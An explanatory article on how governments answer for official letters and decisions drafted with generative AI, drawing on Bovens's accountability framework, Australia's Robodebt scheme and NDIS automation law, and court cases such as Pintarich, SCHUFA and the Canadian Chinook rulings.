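# Accountability of the state when official texts and decisions are machine drafted

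## How governments answer for their texts, and what changes when a machine drafts them

A machine-drafted official text is a letter, order, policy or other government document written wholly or in substantial part by a generative AI system, even if someone edited it afterwards. Generative AI is software, usually a large language model, that produces new text in response to an instruction. Officials in many countries now use it for ordinary paperwork, such as visa refusal letters. Suppose an officer gives a chat tool a prompt (the instruction and material a user supplies) that includes an applicant's file, skims the resulting letter, changes a line and sends it under the officer's own name. The applicant reads that her savings are too small and that her bank statements contradict her employer's reference. Her savings are small, but the software made up the contradiction and the officer missed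 it.

A refusal letter in Canada has already raised the practical questions of who has to explain that sentence, to whom, and what happens to them if they explain it poorly.

### Actors and forums

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, which may be an official or an agency, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

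Bovens deliberately defines accountability narrowly. People use the word for almost anything good about a government, and in that loose sense nobody can establish whether a given official is accountable. Under the narrow definition, an agency that publishes a web page about its use of AI has been transparent, but transparency is only a precondition for accountability, since no particular body has to read the page or act on it. Consulting the public before buying an AI tool is participation rather than accountability, because an account comes after the conduct. Being held to account differs from handing over information because it carries the possibility of consequences, even if nobody ever imposes them.

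In the visa case the actor is the officer or the department. The software cannot be one, since it owes nobody an explanation and has nothing to lose; its output is part of the conduct that the department must justify. There are several possible forums:

- Courts test the decision against detailed legal standards, which is why Bovens calls legal accountability the most unambiguous type.
- Parliaments question ministers, who answer for the officials below them. Lucy Rigby (2026), in *Treasury*, and Ian Murray (2026), in *Department for Culture, Media and Sport*, were both replying to written questions in the UK Parliament about whether AI had helped to draft legislation or policy.
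- Auditors look at how a whole agency spends and manages, and seldom at one letter. They can expose and recommend but usually cannot enforce. After the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the responsible ministry agreed to all five recommendations addressed to it, while the province's procurement agency agreed to four of its five and to part of the other.
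- Ombudsmen investigate complaints from individuals. Many have no power to punish anyone, yet they can be very effective at getting redress, and for their sake Bovens writes of "consequences" and avoids the word "sanctions".
- Archives are missing from Bovens's list and fit the definition awkwardly, since an archive rarely passes judgement on an official. They matter because they look after the public record (the recorded information that the law obliges a public body to keep), and a court or auditor with no record has little to ask about.
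- The public, including voters, the press and interest groups, can embarrass a department. Freedom of information, the legal right to request information that a public body holds, subject to exemptions, gives them material. Bovens leaves it open whether public panels and interest groups are full forums, because they often lack any power to judge or sanction.

These bodies want different things, so a drafting tool could satisfy an auditor who cares about cost and data security and still produce letters that a court strikes down. Forums also face what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people handle a decision that an outsider cannot tell who contributed what. A drafting tool adds the vendor and whoever wrote the department's standard prompt to the people involved.

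### Decisions, rules and briefings

Which forum matters most depends on what sort of text the machine has drafted.

An individual decision, such as a visa refusal or a tax order, settles one person's rights, duties or benefits under a legal power. Lawyers call this an administrative decision. A mistake hurts one identifiable person, who has a strong reason to look for it and can usually take it to a court, a tribunal or an ombudsman.

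Rules and policies apply to many people at once, whether they bind, as regulations do, or only guide, as a caseworker's manual does. An invented fact in a policy can affect every case decided under it, and the people affected may never see the evidence behind the policy. UK departments are more guarded about using AI for these texts, though their limits differ. Rigby told Parliament that the Treasury does not use AI to draft legislation, but that officials do use Microsoft's Copilot and an internal tool, HMT-GPT, when producing policy drafts. Murray, answering for the culture department, said AI also helps with legislative drafting, most commonly by checking and critiquing drafts, and that a lead human drafter is responsible for each one.

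Briefings and answers inform parliaments, journalists, members of the public and ministers who have decisions to make. They usually have no legal effect of their own, so courts seldom examine them directly. But a minister who signs a recommendation may also be adopting the facts in the briefing, so an error there can become part of a binding decision.

### How a language model produces a text

A large language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, often billions. It takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The probability of a whole text is P(w1) × P(w2 | w1) × P(w3 | w1, w2) and so on, where each factor is the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. During training, developers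 adjust the values until the function gives high probability to the tokens that actually came next in an enormous body of writing. Further training makes the model follow instructions and makes it more likely to give answers that people or automatic tests rate well.

Nothing in that basic loop checks whether a sentence is true. Developers can help by adding checks, such as having the system search a database before it writes. But the loop itself still favours likely continuations, which causes trouble with citations. In an English legal letter, the words "as the court held in R" are very likely to be followed by a claimant's name, then "v Secretary of State for the Home Department", then a year. This pattern appears thousands of times in the model's training data, and the model reproduces it perfectly. The details will probably be right if the case is famous, but if the point is obscure or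 no such case exists, the model may fill the pattern with a plausible name and number. False content that a generative AI system presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

Giving the system the right material does not reliably prevent errors. The Auditor General of Ontario examined the purchase of "AI scribes", which listen to a medical consultation and write up the notes. Ontario's procurement agency gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. Nine of the 20 approved systems fabricated content, such as blood tests that nobody in the recording had mentioned. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the tests. Accuracy counted for 4% of a bidder's score, and a domestic presence in Ontario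 for 30%. Two recordings make a small test, and newer systems may do better. Still, turning a conversation into a structured note is similar to turning a visa file into a letter.

Governments have automated decisions for decades with rule-based systems, a quite different technology from AI. These systems apply fixed, pre-written rules to data, such as refusing an application if income exceeds a threshold. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against welfare recipients by averaging their income, was one example. In his lecture *AI and Public Law* (2025), Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, gives a computerised decision tree as a simple case of automation and contrasts it with AI, whose output even well-informed people cannot predict.

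For anyone trying to hold a department to account, rule-based systems and language models differ most in their errors. A rule-based system gives the same output for the same input, and an investigator can trace that output to a line somebody wrote. If the rule is unlawful, finding it once identifies every case it affected. A language model may get 40 letters right and invent a bank statement in the next one. The investigator has no faulty line to find, so someone has to check each letter against its file.

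### Where it enters official work

Officials might also use such a tool before drafting begins. A policy team can ask it what the existing regulations require, or have it summarise documents. The Australian Bureau of Statistics lists summarising documents among its uses of generative AI, and *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes civil servants using it to summarise reports and draft emails. Summaries can leave things out, which was the most common failing of the Ontario scribes. An officer who reads a summary that omits a document decides on less than the applicant sent in. The officer may then write the whole refusal unaided, and nobody would call the letter machine-drafted, even though the decision relied on a machine's summary.

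In the simplest case, a machine writes the first draft. Computer Weekly reports that in a UK government trial, staff at Companies House, the company registry, used Copilot to handle routine customer queries faster. A machine can also revise what a person has written, and its revisions can change the meaning. If it changes "We could not verify your employment" to "You did not provide evidence of employment", the sentence reads just as smoothly but now accuses the applicant of leaving something out.

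Last, an official may use the tool to answer a complaint or a lawyer's letter about a decision already made. The model has no access to what the officer was thinking at the time, but it will still produce a reasonable-sounding explanation from the file and the outcome. English courts already distrust reasons that people construct afterwards.

### How widely officials use it

None of these countries' governments appears to publish the share of its letters or policies that a machine drafted, which would be the most useful figure. The available numbers measure only related things.

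*People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) reports that 343,961 people responded to the UK civil service's staff survey in autumn 2025, and 27% said that AI saved them at least an hour a week. The figure was 57% at the science and technology department and at least 50% at the Treasury, but 22% at the tax authority and the benefits department. This suggests that machine help is more common among people who write policy than in the two big departments that send out tax and benefit decisions, though the time could have been saved on any task, not only drafting. The trend towards wider use is clearer. Kyle (2025) reported to Parliament on a trial of Copilot with 20,000 civil servants in late 2024. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that between October 2025 and February 2026 over 221,000 took part in training that covered drafting advice and correspondence.

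Governments do not always know when their staff use AI. The Auditor General of Ontario found from network records that 12,000 of the province's 55,000 public servants had visited about 400 AI-related websites between April and August 2025. Sites other than the one approved tool accounted for 94% of their generative AI use, and 3% of staff had taken the training course. Not all of those visits were for work. But the Joint Research Centre also heard, in 31 interviews across eight European administrations, that civil servants often experimented with commercial tools outside official channels. If a department does not know that its staff used AI to write a letter, it cannot explain to a court how the letter was written.

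American figures are counts of projects, and one entry may cover a single experiment or a tool available to thousands of staff. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. The 2025 federal inventory lists 3,611 AI uses of every type, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), which puts one-year growth at 105%. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* uses a different 2024 total and puts growth at 69%. It also warns that agencies report their own uses and do so inconsistently.

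IDM's *Agencies Slow To Apply AI To Records Work* reported that 87% of the 175 Australian agencies that answered a National Archives survey in late 2025 use AI in some form, but only 15% use it to manage information. The National Audit Office, the UK's public auditor, found in early 2024 that 37% of the government bodies it surveyed had deployed AI, according to its *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI*.

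### Judicial review, remittal and the signature

An applicant who wants a court to look at a refusal will often have to ask for judicial review, in which the court examines whether an official act was lawful. In England and Wales, as Sales sets out, the court does not typically consider the merits, meaning whether the decision was the best choice. It examines whether the decision-maker (the person or body with the legal power to decide) followed a fair procedure, kept within the limits of that power, weighed the relevant considerations and no others, and reached a result that a reasonable decision-maker could reach. The judge in the visa case might well ask whether the officer relied on a contradiction that was not there, but would not ask whether the applicant deserves a visa.

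The procedure relies mostly on written evidence. Courts do not normally hear witnesses or order the department to hand over its files. They depend instead on the department's duty of candour, which is its obligation to explain the relevant facts fully. An applicant who suspects that software wrote the letter must therefore usually rely on the department to confirm it.

If she wins, the court will normally quash (cancel) the decision and order remittal, which sends it back to the department to decide again. She does not get the visa, and the department may lawfully refuse her again because of her savings alone. Other countries use different tests and terms (Canadian judges mostly ask whether a decision was reasonable, and American courts call remittal "remand"), but their courts also generally leave the new decision to the official.

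Much of this law concerns the reasoning of the person behind the text. Sales describes a case on prison terms in which the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary must show "how his mind is working", and another in which a Home Secretary had gone wrong by acting as a "rubber stamp" for others' advice. Officials have always signed things they did not write. Ministers sign what their staff give them, caseworkers paste in standard paragraphs, and English courts allow a decision-maker to take advice so long as the adviser does not dictate the result. But a person still wrote the words and could in principle explain why.

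Sales expects few difficulties over legal power where AI merely assists an "active human decision-taker". But a reader cannot tell from the finished letter whether the officer was active. Writing a page of reasons used to require at least some knowledge of the file, so the page was modest evidence that somebody had thought about the case. A chat tool will produce the same page whether the officer has studied the file or only pasted it in. Accountability law assumes that whoever signs a text has thought its content through, but nobody at the department had ever thought that the applicant's bank statements contradicted her employer.

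## Legal authority to automate, and what Robodebt showed

An official can refuse a visa or demand a debt only with legal authority, meaning a law that gives the official the power to do so. A department that acts without this authority acts unlawfully, even if its staff worked carefully and the action saved time or money. If a computer is to make the decision, a law may also have to permit that.

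Australian officials have an explicit rule on the second point. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, tells departments that a computer system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. The provision granting that authority must also name, by position or title, who is ultimately responsible. This is usually the minister or agency head, and the law treats the computer's decision as theirs. A forum therefore has an actor to question, in Bovens's sense, even when no person looked at the case. The note is only guidance and does not bind courts.

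The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) identifies 46 provisions in federal Acts that authorise automated decisions, some with safeguards and some with none. It also says a department needs no such authority to automate general administration, such as sorting a minister's letters.

The drafting office counts a system that recommends a decision or summarises a file as automated decision-making, but it requires express authority only where the system makes the decision. Machine drafting fits neither description well. If an officer decides a visa case and a chat tool words the refusal, the department needs no new authority from Parliament. That is true only if the officer actually made the decision, and the Full Federal Court split over a similar point in *Pintarich* (2018).

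One of the 46 provisions dates from 2001 and lets the head of the social security department arrange for computer programs to make decisions. So Parliament had already allowed computers to decide social security matters when Robodebt began in 2015, but the government had no power to demand money on the evidence that Robodebt used.

### How the averaging worked

Robodebt, a federal scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, used rule-based software, not generative AI. The software compared the tax office's record of a person's earnings over a year or a period of employment with the income that person had reported to the benefits agency. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but where the two records disagreed, the system could spread the tax figure evenly over the fortnights and treat the result as the person's actual earnings in each one.

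A woman might earn $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose her job and live on a benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully reporting no income. The system divides her annual earnings of $26,000 by 26 and records $1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

Suppose the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. With no income, she was entitled to $600. With an income of $1,000, she would have been entitled to $600 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $150. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 over 13 fortnights, though the agency had paid her the right amount. Averaging also understates her income while she was working, but this doesn't reduce the alleged debt, because she wasn't claiming the benefit then.

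Averaging is certain to be accurate only for people whose earnings never change, and many people on benefits have irregular work. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, notes that the government's own data contradicted the assumption of steady income. Carney is a law professor who ruled against the scheme as a tribunal member, so he is not a neutral observer, but the courts and the Royal Commission reached the same conclusion about its legality.

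The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Normally a government that says someone owes it money has to prove the debt. Under Robodebt, recipients had to go online and explain the discrepancy, which could mean finding payslips from years earlier. If they could not, the agency used the average. This let the agency stop making most of the inquiries its staff used to make, and the number of debts it raised went from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

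### The advice and rulings that changed nothing

The Department of Social Services was responsible for the law and policy, and the Department of Human Services ran the payments and proposed the scheme. In 2014 Social Services advised that averaging of this kind did not fit the legislation. The proposal still went to Cabinet in 2015 on the basis that it needed no new law. In 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, gave Social Services a draft opinion that the debts had no proper legal basis. Social Services left the opinion in draft, and the government kept issuing debts for more than another year.

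People who challenged their debts often won. They could seek merits review, in which a tribunal remakes the decision instead of only checking that it was lawful. Carney counts about 210 first-level tribunal decisions against the scheme. The government appealed none of them. It paid or conceded in each case and continued with the rest. First-level hearings were private, and the tribunal did not publish its reasons. An appeal would have produced a public ruling that the department had to apply to everyone, and the Royal Commission found that the government avoided appealing for that reason.

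Only about one in 2,000 of the original Robodebt decisions reached merits review. A recipient needed a formal decision before going to the tribunal, and the department routinely refused or delayed one. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but left its doubts about the scheme's legality out of its report.

Deanna Amato's challenge to her debt in the Federal Court finally stopped the averaging. On 27 November 2019, four years after the scheme began, Justice Davies declared, with the Commonwealth's agreement, that an average gave the decision-maker no evidence capable of showing that Amato owed the money, which made the decision "irrational" in the legal sense. Because the government conceded, the point was never argued at trial.

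A class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, then brought a settlement for the others. Justice Murphy approved it in 2021 and called Robodebt "a massive failure of public administration". The settlement cost the Commonwealth $112 million on top of refunds and cancelled debts. Carney, using the Royal Commission's figures, counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people and $1.751 billion that the government had to repay or write off. A second settlement in 2025 cost another $548.5 million, which took the total for refunds, cancelled debts and settlements to about $2.4 billion.

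The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. In *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek quote the commission's finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". They say the commission made 56 recommendations, all of which the government accepted, at least in principle.

### What happened to the officials

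Two bodies have since examined individual conduct. One, a taskforce of the Australian Public Service Commission, found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services, accounted for 12 of the breaches, including failing to make sure that anyone sought legal advice about the scheme.

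The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter. The NACC at first declined to investigate, then opened an inquiry in April 2025 and published the results on 11 March 2026. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names two officials who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, of Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* adds that he knew of the 2014 advice. Serena Wilson, of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

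The NACC cleared the other four, including Campbell and the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was the social services minister when the proposal went to Cabinet (ACOSS, 2026). According to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’*, the NACC found that shortcomings in the departments had kept Morrison from seeing that the advice was misleading. Morrison replied that ministers must be able to rely on what their departments tell them. That is reasonable, but it makes the people who write a briefing solely responsible for its accuracy.

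Nobody is likely to face prosecution. The NACC can compel people to answer questions, but prosecutors cannot use those answers against them. It concluded that without the answers there was too little admissible evidence to prove beyond reasonable doubt that either official had committed an offence. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* says the two are unlikely to suffer more than damage to their reputations. After the findings, the government said it would move to table the sealed chapter in Parliament.

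By Bovens's definition, accountability for Robodebt was uneven. The state paid heavily, and several forums obtained a very full account of what happened. The individuals involved faced mild consequences, up to 11 years after the conduct.

### What carries over to machine drafting

A department using a language model could repeat much of Robodebt's failure, even though the model has little in common with Robodebt's software. The most direct parallel is in legal authority. The government had the power to recover real debts and the power to use computers, but neither allowed it to conclude that someone owed money without evidence of the debt. Officials could easily have supposed that the two powers together covered the scheme. Similarly, the visa officer in the earlier example has the power to refuse applications, but no evidence supports the finding that the applicant's bank statements contradicted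 her employer's reference, just as there was none for the $1,000 that the welfare recipient never earned.

Robodebt's letters also gave people no usable explanation, and machine-drafted letters could be worse. Once someone worked out that the agency had divided a year's income by 26, any recipient with payslips could show the mistake. A drafting tool has no such formula to uncover, and because its letters already give fluent reasons, applicants may not realise that anything needs explaining.

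The records were unreliable too. Cabinet relied on a misleading submission, the Ombudsman received misleading answers, and the most damaging legal opinion stayed in draft. Officials caused all of these failures and could repeat them with any technology. A drafting tool makes it easier to leave no record of how a letter was written, since an officer can close the chat window and keep only the letter.

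Language models make a different kind of error from Robodebt, which repeated one mistake 794,000 times. After the Amato orders, the government could search for debts based on averaging and cancel or refund them in bulk. The shared flaw also helped the victims bring a class action, which requires claimants to have an issue in common. A language model's fabrications are scattered, so an agency can find them only by checking each letter against its file, and the recipients would have little in common on which to sue. A badly written standard prompt could cause a problem more like Robodebt by putting the same legal error into thousands of letters, although the model might not follow the prompt every time.

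Even a uniform error can go unnoticed. Australia's system for cutting off payments to jobseekers who miss their obligations went wrong because its software was not updated when the law changed in April 2022. Carney notes that the review tribunal never detected the error. The Ombudsman reported on it in August 2025, more than three years after the change and two years after the Royal Commission.

### Reform since the Royal Commission

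Two of the Royal Commission's recommendations deal directly with automation. In Recommendation 17.1, the Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It also said that where departments automate decisions, people should have a clear path to review, departmental websites should explain the process in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. In Recommendation 17.2, it asked the government to consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Since the government need only consider the framework and the monitoring power, it can accept both recommendations and still do very little.

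The right to inspect an algorithm suits rule-based systems best, since a language model has no faulty rule for an expert to find. For machine drafting, the power to audit the actual letters would be more useful.

The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. Its summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), records 41 submissions and 20 survey responses. Eighteen of the 20 respondents thought it very important to be able to request a review of an automated decision, though so few responses are weak evidence of wider public opinion. Carney criticises the consultation paper for neglecting how anyone would monitor or enforce the new framework.

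In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework, as one of five AI safety priorities, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The same article reports that the information commissioner's office checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and published the results in January 2026. Only four agencies disclosed that they were automating decisions, and none had published a policy on it.

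Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 without waiting for the government's framework. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require agencies to be open about where they automate, guarantee human oversight of high-risk decisions with a power to override them, and give people a fast right to review. In her speech opening the second reading debate, reported in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, she said the government had implemented neither recommendation. The bill has not become law, and non-government bills seldom pass the House of Representatives without the government's support.

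Chaney's main example was a tool that sets funding levels for older Australians who need care at home. Human assessors enter the information, but for most of a year they could not change a result they believed was wrong. The department had received 834 requests for review by April 2026. The Senate passed a bill to give professional judgement precedence over the tool. Chaney says the government has since allowed assessors to override results, but only "clearly incorrect" ones.

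### The disability insurance law

While the general framework was still pending, Parliament passed a much wider power to automate decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS). The NDIS pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities, and had 774,456 participants in March 2026. The government introduced the bill containing this power in May 2026, mainly to slow the growth in the scheme's cost.

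The Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) explains that the bill lets the chief executive of the agency running the scheme automate the payment or rejection of claims and the approval of some support plans. The minister can add other kinds of decision by legislative instrument. Unusually, the power extends to decisions that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. The drafting office tells departments to seek advice before they request a provision to automate decisions of this kind.

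The government argues that automation makes decisions faster and more consistent. Its explanatory memorandum refers to "high quality, efficient and timely services", and ministers have pointed to routine, low-value claims that meet clear criteria. The Attorney-General's Department argues more generally that hurried staff make mistakes when laws are complicated and frequently amended, and that a well-designed system can treat like cases alike. The memorandum says the minister would add new kinds of decision only after work to establish that they were suitable for automation. It also says that human oversight of a final decision is an appropriate check.

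In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) replied that nothing in the bill required that oversight. All three work at the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, and Santow is a former Human Rights Commissioner. They argued that a computer can safely check whether someone appears on a database of citizens, but that deciding whether a person is at risk of poverty calls for judgement about that person's life. They knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly let a computer make discretionary decisions.

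Brennan and colleagues also objected to how the bill dealt with mistakes. The chief executive alone could replace a computer's decision with a better one and could not delegate that power to staff. Since the chief executive cannot review their own decisions under the existing Act, Brennan and colleagues feared that participants would lose internal review, normally the quickest way to correct an error. But the bill also said that the override power left other review rights intact, so they asked the government to clarify the effect on internal review.

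The government made some concessions. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes a July amendment that requires the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. It also describes an independent review of the whole law in 2029. The department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists the Senate's August amendments, none of which narrows the power to automate.

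The August changes to debt recovery address a problem like Robodebt's. As introduced, the bill made participants liable to repay a claim if they had not kept the required record of it, which the Ombudsman called a potentially "very blunt instrument". The amended version lets people offer other evidence. The agency must also tell them that a debt exists and why, give them 28 days to respond, and then explain any decision to recover the money. These steps restore some of the inquiry that Robodebt removed. National Legal Aid told the Senate inquiry, as abilityNEWS reported it, that people have no right to a review when the agency wrongly raises a debt. The changes do not fully meet that objection, because the response goes back to the agency that made the mistake.

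The Senate passed the bill on 18 August 2026 by 28 votes to 12, after what InDaily Queensland's *Sweeping NDIS changes get the green light* (2026) describes as a deal between the major parties. The bill passed parliament the next day and became law on 20 August, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Introduction into parliament*. The automation provisions took effect a week later.

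After the vote, van Toorn accepted in *NDIS changes* that the law gives automation the clear legal basis that Robodebt lacked, but saw "a striking absence of safeguards". The critics have the stronger argument. If the government wants to automate routine claims, it could have asked for a power limited to them. Under the wider power, a participant can no longer object simply that a computer exercised a discretion, and will have to show that the particular decision lacked evidence or was otherwise unlawful. The power also covers any "computer program", a phrase that appears wide enough to include a language model that assesses a person's needs and then writes the letter explaining the result.

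## Who has decided when a machine wrote the decision

Unless a statute allows a computer to make an official decision, a person must make it, and courts have had to work out how to distinguish that person's decision from the paperwork around it.

Following a 1990 ruling of the High Court of Australia, the Attorney-General's Department describes a decision as "final or operative and determinative" of the matter. In the visa example, the refusal is a decision because it settles the application. A recommendation proposes an outcome that someone else can reject. A draft is text that its author can still change or discard, and a notice tells the person affected what somebody has already decided. The same page can begin as a machine's draft, reach the officer as a recommendation and go out as the notice. A draft written by generative AI already looks like the finished notice, so it is easy to send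 it out without anyone having made the decision.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia took its definition of a decision from *Semunigus*, an earlier refugee case about timing. A tribunal member signed a decision on 12 June 1998 and handed it to the registry. Later that day the applicant's adviser sent further arguments, and the tribunal wrote to the applicant with the result on 18 June. Justice Finn held that the arguments came too late because the member had already decided. On this view, a decision is a conclusion that someone reaches by thinking, followed by an outward act that makes it final, and notice is given afterwards.

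### Pintarich and the unread letter

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, of which about $335,000 was interest for late payment. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest, which the law allowed. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart. Pintarich recalled Celantano telling him by phone that if he paid by February "it will all be over and done with", and Pintarich asked for this in writing to show his bank. Celantano recorded in his own note that the office wanted the tax paid in full while it considered the interest.

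Celantano then keyed some details into a "template bulk issue letter". The system produced and sent a letter that he never read. In it, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, about $17,000 more than the tax alone, and described this "payout figure" as including interest up to the payment date. Celantano could not explain how that sentence had got there. The bank relied on the letter when it lent Pintarich the money, and he paid on time. In May 2015 the office refused to cancel most of the interest and asked him for another $344,604.90.

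A year later, after further requests, the office cancelled a small part of the interest. Pintarich applied for judicial review. He argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest when it sent the letter, and could not use it again.

All three appeal judges agreed with him that the letter naturally meant the lump sum would clear the whole debt, but he lost two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a "mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but Celantano, who wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much interest, had reached no conclusion about it. Nobody else had considered the request either, so no decision had been made.

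A state can therefore deny that its own letter recorded a decision. The majority conceded "some perceived unfairness" and accepted that people might be less able to rely on official letters, but thought this kind of mismatch "unlikely to arise very often". They added that a court would usually want evidence before finding that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion. They also noted that the letter in this case did not expressly mention the request to cancel interest. An agency would presumably find it harder to deny a decision if its letter plainly granted what someone had asked for.

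Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether the officer was following the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. The officer, Celantano, had the authority, was responsible for the case and meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it and signs it without checking. A court's order, he said, is a decision even when it fails to express what the judge intended. He also warned that the expectation of human thought behind every decision might soon be "an artefact of the past", since agencies already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, and he doubted that mismatches between intention and text would stay rare.

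Kerr's approach would not have bound the office to every mistake, because Australian law sometimes lets an official treat a decision as void for a serious legal error and make it again. The Deputy Commissioner chose not to argue this. Pintarich argued for the first time on appeal that the letter had created a contract, and that the office could not go back on a statement he had relied on (estoppel). The court held that it was too late to raise these arguments, so the case leaves open whether either could force the state to honour such a letter.

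Kerr's approach is better for machine-drafted letters. A template contains the same sentences every time, so staff can at least learn what they are. A language model writes each letter anew, and an officer who skims it may miss a sentence that concedes more than the officer intended. The mismatch between letter and intention that the majority thought unusual could become routine. Most of the evidence of what an officer was thinking also comes from the officer, who works for the party that wants to disown the letter.

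### SCHUFA and the score that decides

Under European data protection law, by contrast, a machine's output may count as a decision even though a person acts on it afterwards. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will meet their payment commitments, and lenders use the score. On a narrow reading of Article 22, the lender makes the decision and SCHUFA only supplies a number.

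The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that reading in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (the law firm Michalsons reproduces the ruling's wording). Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that too low a score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", and explains that this mattered even if people at the bank were involved. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. The court left it to a German court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

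*SCHUFA* and *Pintarich* conflict less than they look, because the two courts defined "decision" to answer different questions. In *Pintarich*, the Australian judges were asking whether an official had used a legal power, so they looked for an official's mental process behind the letter. The European judges in *SCHUFA* looked for whatever determined the outcome, because they were asking when a person needs protection from a machine.

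The GDPR covers public authorities as well as banks, so a department in the EU cannot assume that an official's signature takes a case outside Article 22. The ruling was about a probability score, and it does not settle whether Article 22 applies when a language model recommends an outcome in words. The two situations are very similar if officers almost always accept the model's recommendation to refuse, but much less so if the officer has already decided to refuse and the model only words the letter.

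### Chinook and the Canadian courts

Canadian judges ask whether an officer made the decision and whether the reasons are sound. Several of their cases concern Chinook, a tool the immigration department uses to process visa and permit applications. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes it as a program based on Microsoft Excel that displays case data in a more convenient form and helps officers prepare reasons. The department says that Chinook contains no decision-making AI and makes no recommendations. It is therefore an imperfect stand-in for a language model, though in one case it appeared to have generated most of the stock wording in an officer's notes.

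In *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), an Iranian man challenged the refusal of his work permit in the Federal Court of Canada. An officer at the embassy in Ankara had refused it, doubting that he would leave Canada at the end of his stay. The applicant argued that the refusal was based on AI. Justice Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, which does not match the immigration department's description of its Chinook software. But he found that the decision had been made by a visa officer "and not by software", as the legal blog BC Injury Law quotes him. CILA, an association of immigration lawyers, quotes his view that the use of AI was "irrelevant", since an officer had decided and the court's task was to examine whether the decision was fair and reasonable.

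In *Mehrara* (2024), the applicants won without proving anything against Chinook, the department's software tool. Justice Battista of the Federal Court of Canada set aside the refusal of a study permit because the officer had doubted the applicant's study and career plan without addressing detailed evidence that supported it. The applicants had also argued that Chinook interfered with the officer's freedom to decide and that the department had not kept some of what Chinook produced. Battista found too little connection between Chinook and the officer's mistake. In an earlier case, *Khosravi*, Justice Grammond had warned that a refusal may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application.

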